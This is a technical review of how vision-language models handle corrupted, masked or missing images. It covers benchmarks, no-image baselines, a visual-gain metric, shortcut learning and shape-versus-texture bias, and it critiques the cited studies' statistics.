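Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, compared reading with object recognition by corrupting the images in TextVQA and GQA. They applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to create TextVQA-C, with 5,000 questions, and GQA-C, with 12,578. They tested only LLaVA 1.5, which is far behind current models. On clean images it scored about 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. The table shows its approximate accuracy at severity 5.

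| Corruption | TextVQA-C | GQA-C |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 45% | 45% |
| Zoom blur | 45% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 51–52% | 53% |
| Elastic transformation | 52% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 53% | below 50% |
| Impulse noise | 53% | 50% |
| Frost | 53% | 53% |
| Glass blur | 56% | just below 50% |

Usama and colleagues conclude that blur and snow harm reading most, while frost and impulse noise are especially harmful to questions about objects. Zoom blur did lower reading accuracy by about 12 points and defocus blur by about 7, and snow was the worst weather effect for reading. But the object results don't fit this summary well, because pixelation, elastic transformation and glass blur all left GQA accuracy lower than frost did. The paper also contradicts itself on glass blur, describing it in one passage as the mildest blur for reading, with 56% accuracy at severity 5, and listing it in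 another among the worst.

Motion blur lowered scores by about 6 points on TextVQA and more than 9 on GQA, and glass blur lowered them by under 2 points on TextVQA and more than 12 on GQA. This is the opposite of what the example of the letter and the dog would suggest, which is that blur harms reading more than object recognition.

Image size may explain the surprise. TextVQA's photographs are often about 1,000 pixels wide and GQA's about 500, and LLaVA 1.5 shrinks both to 336. If Usama and colleagues corrupted the pictures at their original size, shrinking removed more of the noise and glass blur from TextVQA's pictures than from GQA's. Shrinking would not weaken zoom blur or pixelation in the same way, because their strength grows with the size of the picture. This is consistent with the finding that these two corruptions harmed reading most.

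The prompts may also have contained some of the answers. LLaVA 1.5's standard evaluation script for TextVQA adds to the prompt a list of words that text-recognition software found in the clean picture. Usama and colleagues' clean score of 57.5% is close to the 58.2% that LLaVA's developers reported with that list. If Usama and colleagues used the script, the model could often copy the right word however blurred the picture was. Xing and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Defocus blur lowered LLaVA 1.5's TextVQA score by only 4 points, from 58.2% to 54.1%, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by 24 points, from 77.9% to 54.2%.

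### Thirty-four abilities in MLLM-IC

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, sort questions by ability in much more detail. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, combines 40 types of corruption with 34 abilities in five groups: judging the overall scene, recognising objects and their parts, perceiving spatial relations, reasoning from knowledge, and reasoning logically from what the picture shows. For corruptions with no natural upper limit, they set the highest severity to the strongest level at which people could still recognise the image. This makes severity somewhat more comparable across corruptions, although recognising an image is easier than reading its small print.

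On a reduced set of 50 questions per ability, 11 models averaged 65.0% with clean pictures. Blur was the most harmful of nine families of corruption, lowering the average to 55.1%, compared with 58.0% for noise and 61.9% for weather. GPT-4o lost 16.9 points to blur and 6.6 to noise, while LLaVA 1.5 lost 8.5 to blur and 6.4 to noise.

The breakdown by ability gives only moderate support to the idea that fine detail matters. Qiu, Kan and colleagues found that the performance of DeepSeek-VL, an open model, fell between the mildest and the strongest blur by 0.25 for recognising objects and their parts and by 0.17 for spatial relations. These figures are apparently shares of the accuracy at the mildest level. Knowing that a cup is to the left of a plate requires less detail than identifying the cup's handle, but the model still has to find the cup and the plate first. The researchers say the mechanism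 behind these differences remains unexplored.

### A prediction about small models

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* tested its prediction that blur harms encoders with a fixed input size more than encoders that adapt to image size. It compared two models small enough for a consumer graphics card, SmolVLM2-500M, which has a fixed input size, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which adapts and ran with 4-bit weights. Both models answered 100 questions again after a Gaussian blur, and accuracy fell from 100% to 97% for each. The 95% interval for each loss was 0 to 7 points, and a test for a difference between the models gave p = 0.68.

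The prediction failed, but the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Each model lost three answers, on different pictures. Since Qwen lost three, SmolVLM2 would have had to lose about 12 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The blur was also weaker than its stated s of 2 pixels, because the program cut the kernel off at 5 by 5 pixels, which reduced the actual standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels.

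Two follow-up tests used the same 100 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the 4-bit compression scored 97% before and after the blur, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 81% to 77%. The study takes the first result as a sign that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur. However, the compressed version also scored 97% on blurred pictures. It did better only on clean ones, where it scored 100% because the researcher had chosen questions that it answered correctly.

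### Hidden words that appear when a picture shrinks

Removing detail can also help when the answer lies in the coarse structure and the detail obscures it. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to make 112 pictures of ordinary scenes, each of which also forms a large word or object. In a park scene, for example, the light and dark areas of trees and buildings might spell out a name. People can find the hidden word or object by stepping back or squinting.

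Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost never found the hidden content. Their accuracy was between 0 and 5.4%, and rose to at most 10.7% when the question named the hidden content. Li, Cai and Wang then shrank the pictures from 512–1,440 pixels to 32–128 pixels, and accuracy rose to 91–100% for each model and type of content. They summarise this as over 99%, but that is true of only five of the 11 models, and the average is about 97.6%.

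Chance can't explain this. The hidden words had to match exactly, and o4-mini went from 0 to 56 out of 56.

The worked example in reverse gives a simple explanation of why shrinking helps. Suppose a hidden word has strokes 60 pixels wide in a picture of 1,024 pixels. Shrinking the picture to 64 pixels removes detail with a cycle below 32 pixels, such as leaves and window frames, but the strokes are still almost 4 pixels wide. LLaVA 1.5's software scales every picture to 336 pixels before the encoder receives it, so the hidden word covers the same share of the encoder's input whether or not the picture was shrunk first. Shrinking still raised the model's accuracy on hidden words from 0 to 91%, so the loss of detail must have helped, rather than the smaller image. A strong Gaussian blur should work too, though *SemVink* doesn't test this.

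Li, Cai and Wang attribute the failures to redundancy. They found about 1,000 nearly identical visual tokens for a full-size picture and about 10 for a shrunken one, and argue that the repeated tokens obscure the hidden pattern. But in a model that adapts to image size, a small picture produces fewer tokens of every kind. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture has over 5,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a 128 by 128 pixel picture has about 80, so the share of repeated tokens may have changed much less than their number. Changing brightness and contrast nearly always failed, but Li, Cai and Wang tried this on only one picture with five models.

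The pictures are also unusual because their designers put the scene and the answer at different scales. Few questions about ordinary photographs are like this, so the result doesn't suggest that blur would generally help.

### The visual quality paradox

Xing and colleagues make the broader claim that degraded pictures can improve models' answers to ordinary questions that require reasoning. They call this the visual quality paradox. In their main example, LLaVA 1.5 scored 23.3% on MathVista with clean pictures, 24.2% with Gaussian noise and 24.4% with either motion or defocus blur. The average gain across five corruptions was 1.08 points.

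Xing and colleagues give no significance tests, but the standard error can be roughly estimated. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions. If corruption switches one answer in ten between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1 point, so a gain of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. All five corruptions produced a gain, but this adds little evidence because each is compared with the same clean score. If that score happened to be low, every corruption would appear to help. In their other example, LLaVA 1.6 gains 0.35 points on ScienceQA, or about seven answers out of roughly 2,000.

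The fog results look unreliable. For Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision, all 40 scores with fog are identical to the clean ones, which suggests that those models received clean pictures. LLaVA 1.6 made the one gain large enough to take seriously, rising from 26.5% to 30.7% on MathVista with fog, although motion and defocus blur lowered its score slightly. If it also received clean pictures, the 4.2-point gain would only be the difference between two runs on the same images.

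Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which was much more accurate on MathVista, did not improve under any corruption on any question set. Defocus blur lowered its MathVista score from 61.6% to 56.5%. One would expect this if the paradox came from models that scored low enough for chance to hide a small loss.

To explain the gains, Xing and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes to an answer. They used entropy to measure how widely LLaVA 1.5's attention was spread, calculated as −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the share of attention on region i. Entropy was generally lower for degraded pictures and fell further as severity rose. They suggest that degradation helps the model concentrate on the relevant regions. But they measured this on ScienceQA, where LLaVA 1.5's accuracy barely changed, and they did not test whether the questions with more concentrated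 attention were the ones the model newly answered correctly. Attention might also narrow because the rest of the picture has become less informative.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* that a model's predictions can deteriorate under corruption even while its accuracy rises slightly.

Similar gains appear with newer models, again on small tests. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) averaged scores over blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping. On a set of difficult chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose from 13.0% to 17.8%. The percentages suggest a set of about 46 questions, so the gain is about two more right answers.

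The largest gain on ordinary pictures comes from *Reading ≠ Seeing*, where mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. The paper suggests that compression smooths away fine noise that makes fonts harder to recognise. That is possible, but compression also adds faint block edges, and both blur and stronger compression lowered the best model's score in the same test.

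## How well models answer without the image

A model may keep its accuracy on corrupted images because it can still make out what they show, or because it never needed them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme example of the second case, a small text-only language model trained on about 573,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored every vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Blurring the X-rays could not change its score, so it would appear perfectly robust in a test that measures only the drop in accuracy.

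*MMGist* (2026) describes two main ways to answer a question without the image. The wording or the options may leave only one plausible answer, or the question may ask for a fact that the model already knows. For example, a question about what happens to the foxes in a food web when the rabbits die out can be answered without the diagram. *MMGist* tested five recent models on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, without showing them the diagrams, and they answered 66.7% correctly.

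### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A model's no-image score is its accuracy when it receives the questions without the images. Saxena and colleagues use it to define two further measures:

visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image score

relative corruption error = accuracy drop / visual gain × 100%

The relative corruption error is 0% if a corruption does no harm and 100% if it removes the whole benefit of having the image. Above 100%, the model does worse with the damaged picture than with none. (The relative corruption error in ImageNet-C is a different measure.)

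On MMBench, the nine models that answer directly have an average visual gain of 46.7 points. Mild glass blur lowers their accuracy by 8.1 points, or about 17% of that gain. The same drop is only 9% of their clean accuracy of 88%, which includes questions the models can answer without the image.

Most corruptions still look mild by this stricter measure. The relative corruption error on MMBench averages 1.6%, 4.0% and 9.7% at the low, middle and high settings. Strong shot noise removes about 11% of the image's contribution for the Qwen models and 27% for the InternVL models. Answering from the wording therefore doesn't explain why these models tolerate so many corruptions on MMBench, where the image contributes a lot to their accuracy.

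### Is MMMU-Pro a good test of noise?

The same nine models gain much less from the images in MMMU-Pro.

| Average of nine models | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 36% |
| No-image score | 41% | 24% |
| Visual gain, in points | 46.7 | 11.9 |
| Loss to mild glass blur, in points | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Share of visual gain lost | 17% | 46% |

Glass blur lowers scores by fewer points on MMMU-Pro, but it removes nearly half of the image's contribution there. Comparing only the point drops would therefore give the wrong idea of which test the blur damages more.

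Saxena and colleagues explain the small gain by saying that MMMU-Pro lets models fall back on language. That is only part of the reason. The models answer fewer questions blind on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, 24% against 41%. Their gain is small mainly because they also fail most of the questions with the image in front of them. Stronger models get more out of the same pictures:

| Model on MMMU-Pro | With images | Without | Visual gain |
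|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 24.4% | 7.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0% | 26.9% | 15.1 |
| GLM-5.2 with added encoder | 56.8% | 42.3% | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 with added encoder | 62.9% | 41.9% | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 |

The rows come from three studies with different set-ups. The first two models replied with a single letter, while the others could reason before answering. Asadi and colleagues tested the last three models and describe their questions as having four options, whereas the other models chose among up to ten. But even within Asadi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro gained twice as much from the images as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so visual gain depends on the model as well as the questions.

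Qwen3-VL-4B, the model with the smallest visual gain, did slightly better on corrupted MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones. It beat its clean score in 99 of the 133 settings, and its average relative corruption error was −6.8%, which means its accuracy rose by about half a point. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model hardly relies on the images in this test. The small visual gain does suggest that, but the 99 improvements add little evidence, because a single clean score that was slightly too low could produce most of them, as with the visual quality paradox. The same model can use images in MMBench, where it gains 48.2 points from them and loses accuracy when they are corrupted.

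MMMU-Pro is a poor test of how noise affects small models that answer directly, because the image adds only 11.9 points to their score, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. A corruption that removes a tenth of the image's contribution would lower their score by about 1.2 points on MMMU-Pro and 4.7 on MMBench. Measuring both losses with the same relative precision would take about 15 times as many questions on MMMU-Pro, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss.

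The test works better for GLM-5.3, which has a larger visual gain and answered all 1,730 questions. Based on Lee and colleagues' results, noise at σ = 0.10 probably removes no more than 7% of that gain. Ignoring the images can't explain why the model tolerates fainter noise, because its accuracy fell to its no-image score at σ = 1.0.

### Hiding three quarters of the picture

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on MMBench and three other question sets, hiding random blocks that covered 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each picture. They report that accuracy drops only "marginally" even with 75% hidden, and conclude that the models often answer from correlations in the text.

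The experiment doesn't establish this, because the share of the picture that random blocks cover can differ from the share of the evidence they hide. With three quarters of a beach photograph covered, scattered patches of sand and water still show that it is a beach, but a question about a small sign depends on whether the blocks cover that sign. The decisive comparison is between 75% and 100% coverage. If accuracy collapses only at 100%, the models were using what remained visible, whereas if it hardly falls even then, they were answering from the text. Lv and colleagues plot the results without stating the accuracies, and they don't discuss this difference.

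Results from VLM-RobustBench suggest that models can lose a large part of an image and still benefit from the rest. Its strongest central occlusion blocks the middle of the image at a setting of 0.5. This covers half the image's area, or a quarter if the setting refers to width and height. On MMBench, where the models demonstrably need the images, this occlusion lowered scores by 5.7 to 9.0 points for the three models for which it was among the five worst corruptions. Those losses are roughly 12 to 21% of the visual gain.

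Lv and colleagues contrast masking part of the image, which barely changes accuracy, with adding hints to the text, which changes it a lot. One type of hint raised GPT-4o's score on MathVision, a set of math problems with diagrams, from 33.5% to 83.2%. They describe this hint as a change of format that adds no information, but a gain of about 50 points from formatting alone is hard to believe. In their illustration, the hint supplies the target answer, so its effect isn't comparable to that of masking part of the image.

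A test that damages the part of the picture the question is about gives stronger evidence than one that uses random blocks. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only that region, for six models and three question sets. The model's next-token probabilities hardly changed on 40 to 97% of the samples, depending on the model and the set. The model may be ignoring the region, or the region may still be recognisable, as a large dog is after a mild blur.

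Tests with stronger blur make the second explanation less likely. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied increasingly strong Gaussian blur to the images in twelve question sets. A substantial share of answers stayed the same at every blur level and still counted as correct.

### Questions that require the image

A stable score under image corruption is much better evidence of robust vision if the questions can't be answered from their wording alone. To find such questions, *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 models on existing question sets without the images and removed the questions they could solve. In its "General" category, over 70% of the questions were answerable without the image.

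Asadi and colleagues removed from MMMU-Pro every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without the image. Only 428 of the 1,730 questions remained, even though MMMU-Pro's creators had already tried to exclude questions that text-only models can solve. The three quarters that were removed include many questions that do require the image, because three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one right answer on 58% of questions.

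The filtered set shows how the models perform on questions they couldn't answer from the wording alone. With the images, the three models answered 67–73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so they were clearly using the images. But on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the same filtering lowered scores from 62–69% on the full set to 15–23% on the 240 remaining questions. That is about the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so adding noise could hardly lower the models' accuracy on those questions any further.

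Other researchers write new questions that depend on the picture from the start. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks that people solve intuitively by looking, such as judging whether a musician could reach the conductor without standing up. Without the images, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort passed only four tasks on all three attempts and 67 on at least one.

Those few passes look like luck. A model guessing at random between two answers would be right at least once in three attempts with probability 7/8, and right all three times with probability 1/8. With random guessing, about ten of the 67 tasks passed at least once should have been passed every time, but only four were. In one case, the model failed all three attempts with the image, then correctly answered which side a hockey puck went past on without it.

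SPD-Faith Bench also requires the image. It consists of 3,000 pairs of photographs with small differences, such as a missing object or a changed colour, and the question of whether two pictures are the same contains no clue to the answer. It would have suited a test that hides parts of the pictures, but Lv and colleagues ran their masking test on the other sets.

### What counts as "no image"?

Vision-language models train mostly on questions that come with pictures, so a question without one is unfamiliar input. Researchers remove the picture in different ways. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models that accept text alone received only the question and options, while the others received a uniform grey image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used a black image for every model. Lee and colleagues sent GLM-5.3 no image and also deleted the markers that show where an image would go.

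The way a test removes the image can reverse its conclusion. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), models choose a control action from a picture of a road. The small model SmolVLM kept its usual action on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but on fewer than 10% when the image was missing. The model seems to ignore the road in the first test and to depend on it almost completely in the second, but it mostly depends on being given some image.

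*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) found similar differences in a task on possessive words. GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with a blank one and 26.6% with an unrelated one. An unrelated image contains false evidence, so a low score shows that the model uses the image, but doesn't measure how well it can answer from text. Blank images can also distort this measurement, since they occasionally made accuracy worse than text alone in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026).

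A model's accuracy without the image also depends on its instructions. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro in two ways: they left out the images without saying so, or they told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asking for a guess lowered accuracy in 23 of the 30 subjects and raised it in five. They suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if the image were there, but not when it is told to guess. Whatever the reason, a study that asks for a guess will report a larger visual gain for the same model than one that leaves out the image silently.

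*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains models to say when an image doesn't support an answer, and they stop answering questions about blank images. This is better behaviour, but it lowers the no-image score towards zero and so raises the visual gain, even if the model's vision hasn't improved. The model's relative corruption error would then be lower for the same loss of accuracy.

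Adding images sometimes stops a model from giving a usable answer. On questions that require comparing several pictures, GLM-5.2 gave no usable answer 44.5% of the time with the images and 1.7% of the time without them. Lee and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random choices, so unfinished answers, as well as weak vision, kept the measured gain from the images to 1.8 points.

A high no-image score also doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture when it has one. A person who knows that bananas are yellow may still look at a banana before naming its color. The control measures what a model can do from text alone. A noisy picture may still mislead a model that can answer from text, as it did with some of Kang and colleagues' models.

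### Dividing by a small visual gain

The relative corruption error is unreliable when the visual gain is small. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, two corruptions have errors above 100%, which Saxena and colleagues describe as "truly adversarial". But each lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, only 0.3 points more than the visual gain of 7.1.

The difference is probably a single question. Saxena and colleagues report a sample of 532 questions, but Qwen3-VL-4B's clean score of 31.5% isn't possible with that total, since 167 right answers make 31.4% and 168 make 31.6%. The clean scores and visual gains of all nine models do fit a total of 324. If that is the total, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 23 more questions correctly with the clean image than without an image, and 24 fewer with each of the two corruptions than with the clean image.

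Chance affects the visual gain as well as the loss. If removing the image switches a quarter of the model's answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain on 324 questions is about 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 12 points. If a corruption lowers accuracy by 2 points, that loss could be anywhere from a sixth of the gain to all of it. On MMBench, the same model gains 48.2 points, so a 2-point loss is about 4% of the gain, and chance in the gain barely changes that figure.

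The ratio is meaningless when the image lowers a model's accuracy. One task in BLINK, a set of visual perception tests, is to compare how dark two surfaces are. GLM-5.2 scored 14.1 points lower on it with the image than without. Because this visual gain is negative, a corruption that lowered accuracy further would get a negative relative corruption error, as if it had improved accuracy.

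## What a shortcut is, and whether models go by texture or shape

A model that answers from the wording of a question can get the right answer in a way nobody intended, which researchers call a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

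### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

A decision rule gives an answer for every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. They illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

| Set of rules | What a rule must get right | A rule that goes no further |
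|---|---|---|
| All rules | nothing | say "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Training solutions | the training pictures | memorise those pictures |
| Test solutions | new pictures of the same kind as well | go by location |
| Intended solution | different kinds of pictures as well | (none: going by shape works throughout) |

The network learned the location rule. It sorted new pictures correctly when they followed the same pattern, but did no better than chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test has to vary the sizes to expose that rule. Moderate noise wouldn't expose the location rule, because a bright shape in the top right corner stays there when the picture is grainy.

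Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. The location rule is wrong only because people mean a shape when they say "star". If the task were to identify which of two machines stamped each picture, and each machine always used the same two corners, location would be the intended rule and shape the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They also say a good test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out pictures of pure noise. A failure is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the intended rule would still have given the right answer.

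### Cows, leaf hairs and fog

Texture, fragile detail and unfamiliar pictures are different things, though discussions of shortcuts often treat them as the same problem. A texture cue is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. A fragile cue is one that a small change to the picture can destroy. An unfamiliar picture is unlike those the model trained on. None of these has to conflict with what people intended. For example, a zebra's stripes are a texture, but they are a good reason to say "zebra". They needn't be fragile either, because broad stripes survive a mild blur.

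Recognising cows by the grass around them is a standard example of a shortcut, because a model that does this fails when the cow is on a beach. But a green field stays recognisable under noise or blur that hides the cow's eyes and ears, so this model could do better in a corruption test than one that relies on the cow itself. Grass would also be legitimate evidence if the question were whether the photograph shows farmland.

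Failing on a blurred photograph isn't always a sign of a shortcut. Botanists intentionally identify some plants by tiny hairs on their leaves, which a mild blur can nearly erase. If nothing else in the photograph separates two similar species, a botanist has no better rule to use. But if the outline of the leaf would have been enough to tell them apart, failing because of looking only at the hairs is a sign of a shortcut, since a better rule would have succeeded.

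When a model fails on a degraded image, the image may contain no usable information, or the model may not have learned to use what remains. These two causes are hard to tell apart. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on ordinary pictures from 20 ImageNet classes. It classified about 87% of clean pictures correctly, but 43% under Gaussian blur. They then used blurred pictures to adjust only the settings that scale and shift the signals between layers, and accuracy on blurred pictures rose to 77%. The filters that pick out patterns had not changed, so the network must already have learned features that survive blur.

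Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the network had given these features too little weight. One could call this unfamiliarity, since nothing in its training had required a different weighting, or a reliance on fine detail. The experiment doesn't show which description is right.

A more direct test is to change the right answer while leaving the misleading cues in place. *Evaluating Vision Language Models Through Concept Hacking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 45 pairs of experiments and 209 models. In one pair, the ordinary picture shows a bridge that only seems to narrow with distance, and the altered picture shows a bridge that really does narrow. A model that always answers that bridges keep their width will get the first right and the second wrong. No model came close to human performance, and models of all sizes relied on shortcuts. However, tapering bridges are unusual,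 so a wrong answer alone could also reflect unfamiliarity. A model shows a clearer sign of a shortcut if it consistently gives the answer that was right for the ordinary picture instead of guessing.

### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave fragile cues an exact definition. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

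E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

Some features are predictive but fragile, meaning that an attack can make them unreliable. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, including fragile ones.

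To show that such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that a trained network mistook it for another of the ten classes, chosen at random. The changes were so slight that people could hardly see them. The researchers then relabelled each picture with the mistaken class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

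In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, for example "cat" for every dog. The new network still scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. This result is more convincing because a network that had learned from the visible dogs would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the patterns' fragility is partly a human judgement, because people chose the measure by which the changes count as small.

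Other work limits how far this explanation applies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides the fragile features into those that respond to artefacts of the dataset and those that respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are closely tied to meaningful ones. A model that uses the second kind isn't necessarily ignoring what the picture shows.

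The definition concerns deliberate attacks, not random noise. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, Gaussian noise makes its value less certain but, apart from the effect of clipping, doesn't change E[y · f(x)]. A feature that fails under attack may therefore still work well under random noise, so the CIFAR-10 experiment isn't evidence about ordinary image noise.

### The cue-conflict test

The best-known claim about superficial cues in vision is that networks classify images by texture, while people classify them by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that had conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They used software that transfers the style of one picture to another, and made 1,280 such images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures.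 Ten people were told that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each image briefly and clicked on a category.

The measure is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks trained on ImageNet.

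Geirhos and colleagues suggested that ImageNet lets networks use texture as a shortcut, because a network doesn't need to learn shapes if textures are enough. They cited a network that can combine only evidence from separate pieces of 9 by 9 pixels. Its five best guesses still included the right class for 70% of ImageNet's test pictures. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each picture has the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81%. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture had come from the training pictures.

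### Shape bias in vision-language models

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) gave the test to 23 vision-language models. They excluded 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same category, which left 1,200. The models either chose from a list of the 16 categories or wrote a short description, which software matched to a category.

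| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| Vision-language models, short description (average) | 63.9% |
| Vision-language models, choice from a list (average) | 61.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder that many of them use | about 60% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |

When choosing from the list, individual models scored between 52.9% and 73.8%. On average, 78.9% of their answers matched one of the two cues, with roughly 49% matching shape and 30% matching texture. GPT-4V followed texture more than most of the other models did and refused to answer about 10% of the questions. All 23 models date from 2023 or early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

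Both the encoder and the language model affect a vision-language model's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 models with their own encoders and found that the model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below the encoder's to 7.4 points above it. They also measured the probability of each answer in three models, where either the shape or the texture nearly always received almost all of it. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder's features contain information about both cues, but the language model discards one of them.

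Changing the prompt shifted the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49% to 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. A second language model had searched for the most effective prompts using the same test images, so the range might be smaller on new images. Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and name the texture. Shape bias therefore depends partly on what the question asks for, and a model that answers by shape may still be able to recognise the texture.

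Training with text seems to make models rely more on shape. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers and found that the CLIP models had a stronger shape bias. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced one CLIP model's shape bias from 57.5% to 40.1%, but fine-tuning that continued to match images with texts left it at 56.1%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape when language guides an encoder's training.

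Text can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the 2024 preprint of *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, CLIP encoders that cut the picture into patches had a shape bias of about 57 to 66%, while two ResNet-based CLIP encoders had 21% and 25%. Shape bias also varied with image size. In all seven pairs of CLIP models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned at two image sizes, the version fine-tuned on larger images had the lower shape bias and equal or slightly higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Larger images show more surface detail, so some models may go by shape partly because they receive less texture.

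### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks became less accurate, but their shape bias in the cue-conflict test rose. By a separate measure, their ability to use both cues declined.

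The images are also uneven, with texture that overwhelms the shape in some and is unrecognisable in others. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. People's strong preference for shape in this test may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify.

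A third problem is that the test counts only a short list of categories. If a classifier's best guess is "rabbit" but only "cat" and "dog" count, the test records whichever of those ranks higher. When standard networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The multiple-choice test for vision-language models has the same weakness. These models had a similar average when they described the images freely, which is some reassurance, although software still matched each description to one of the 16 categories.

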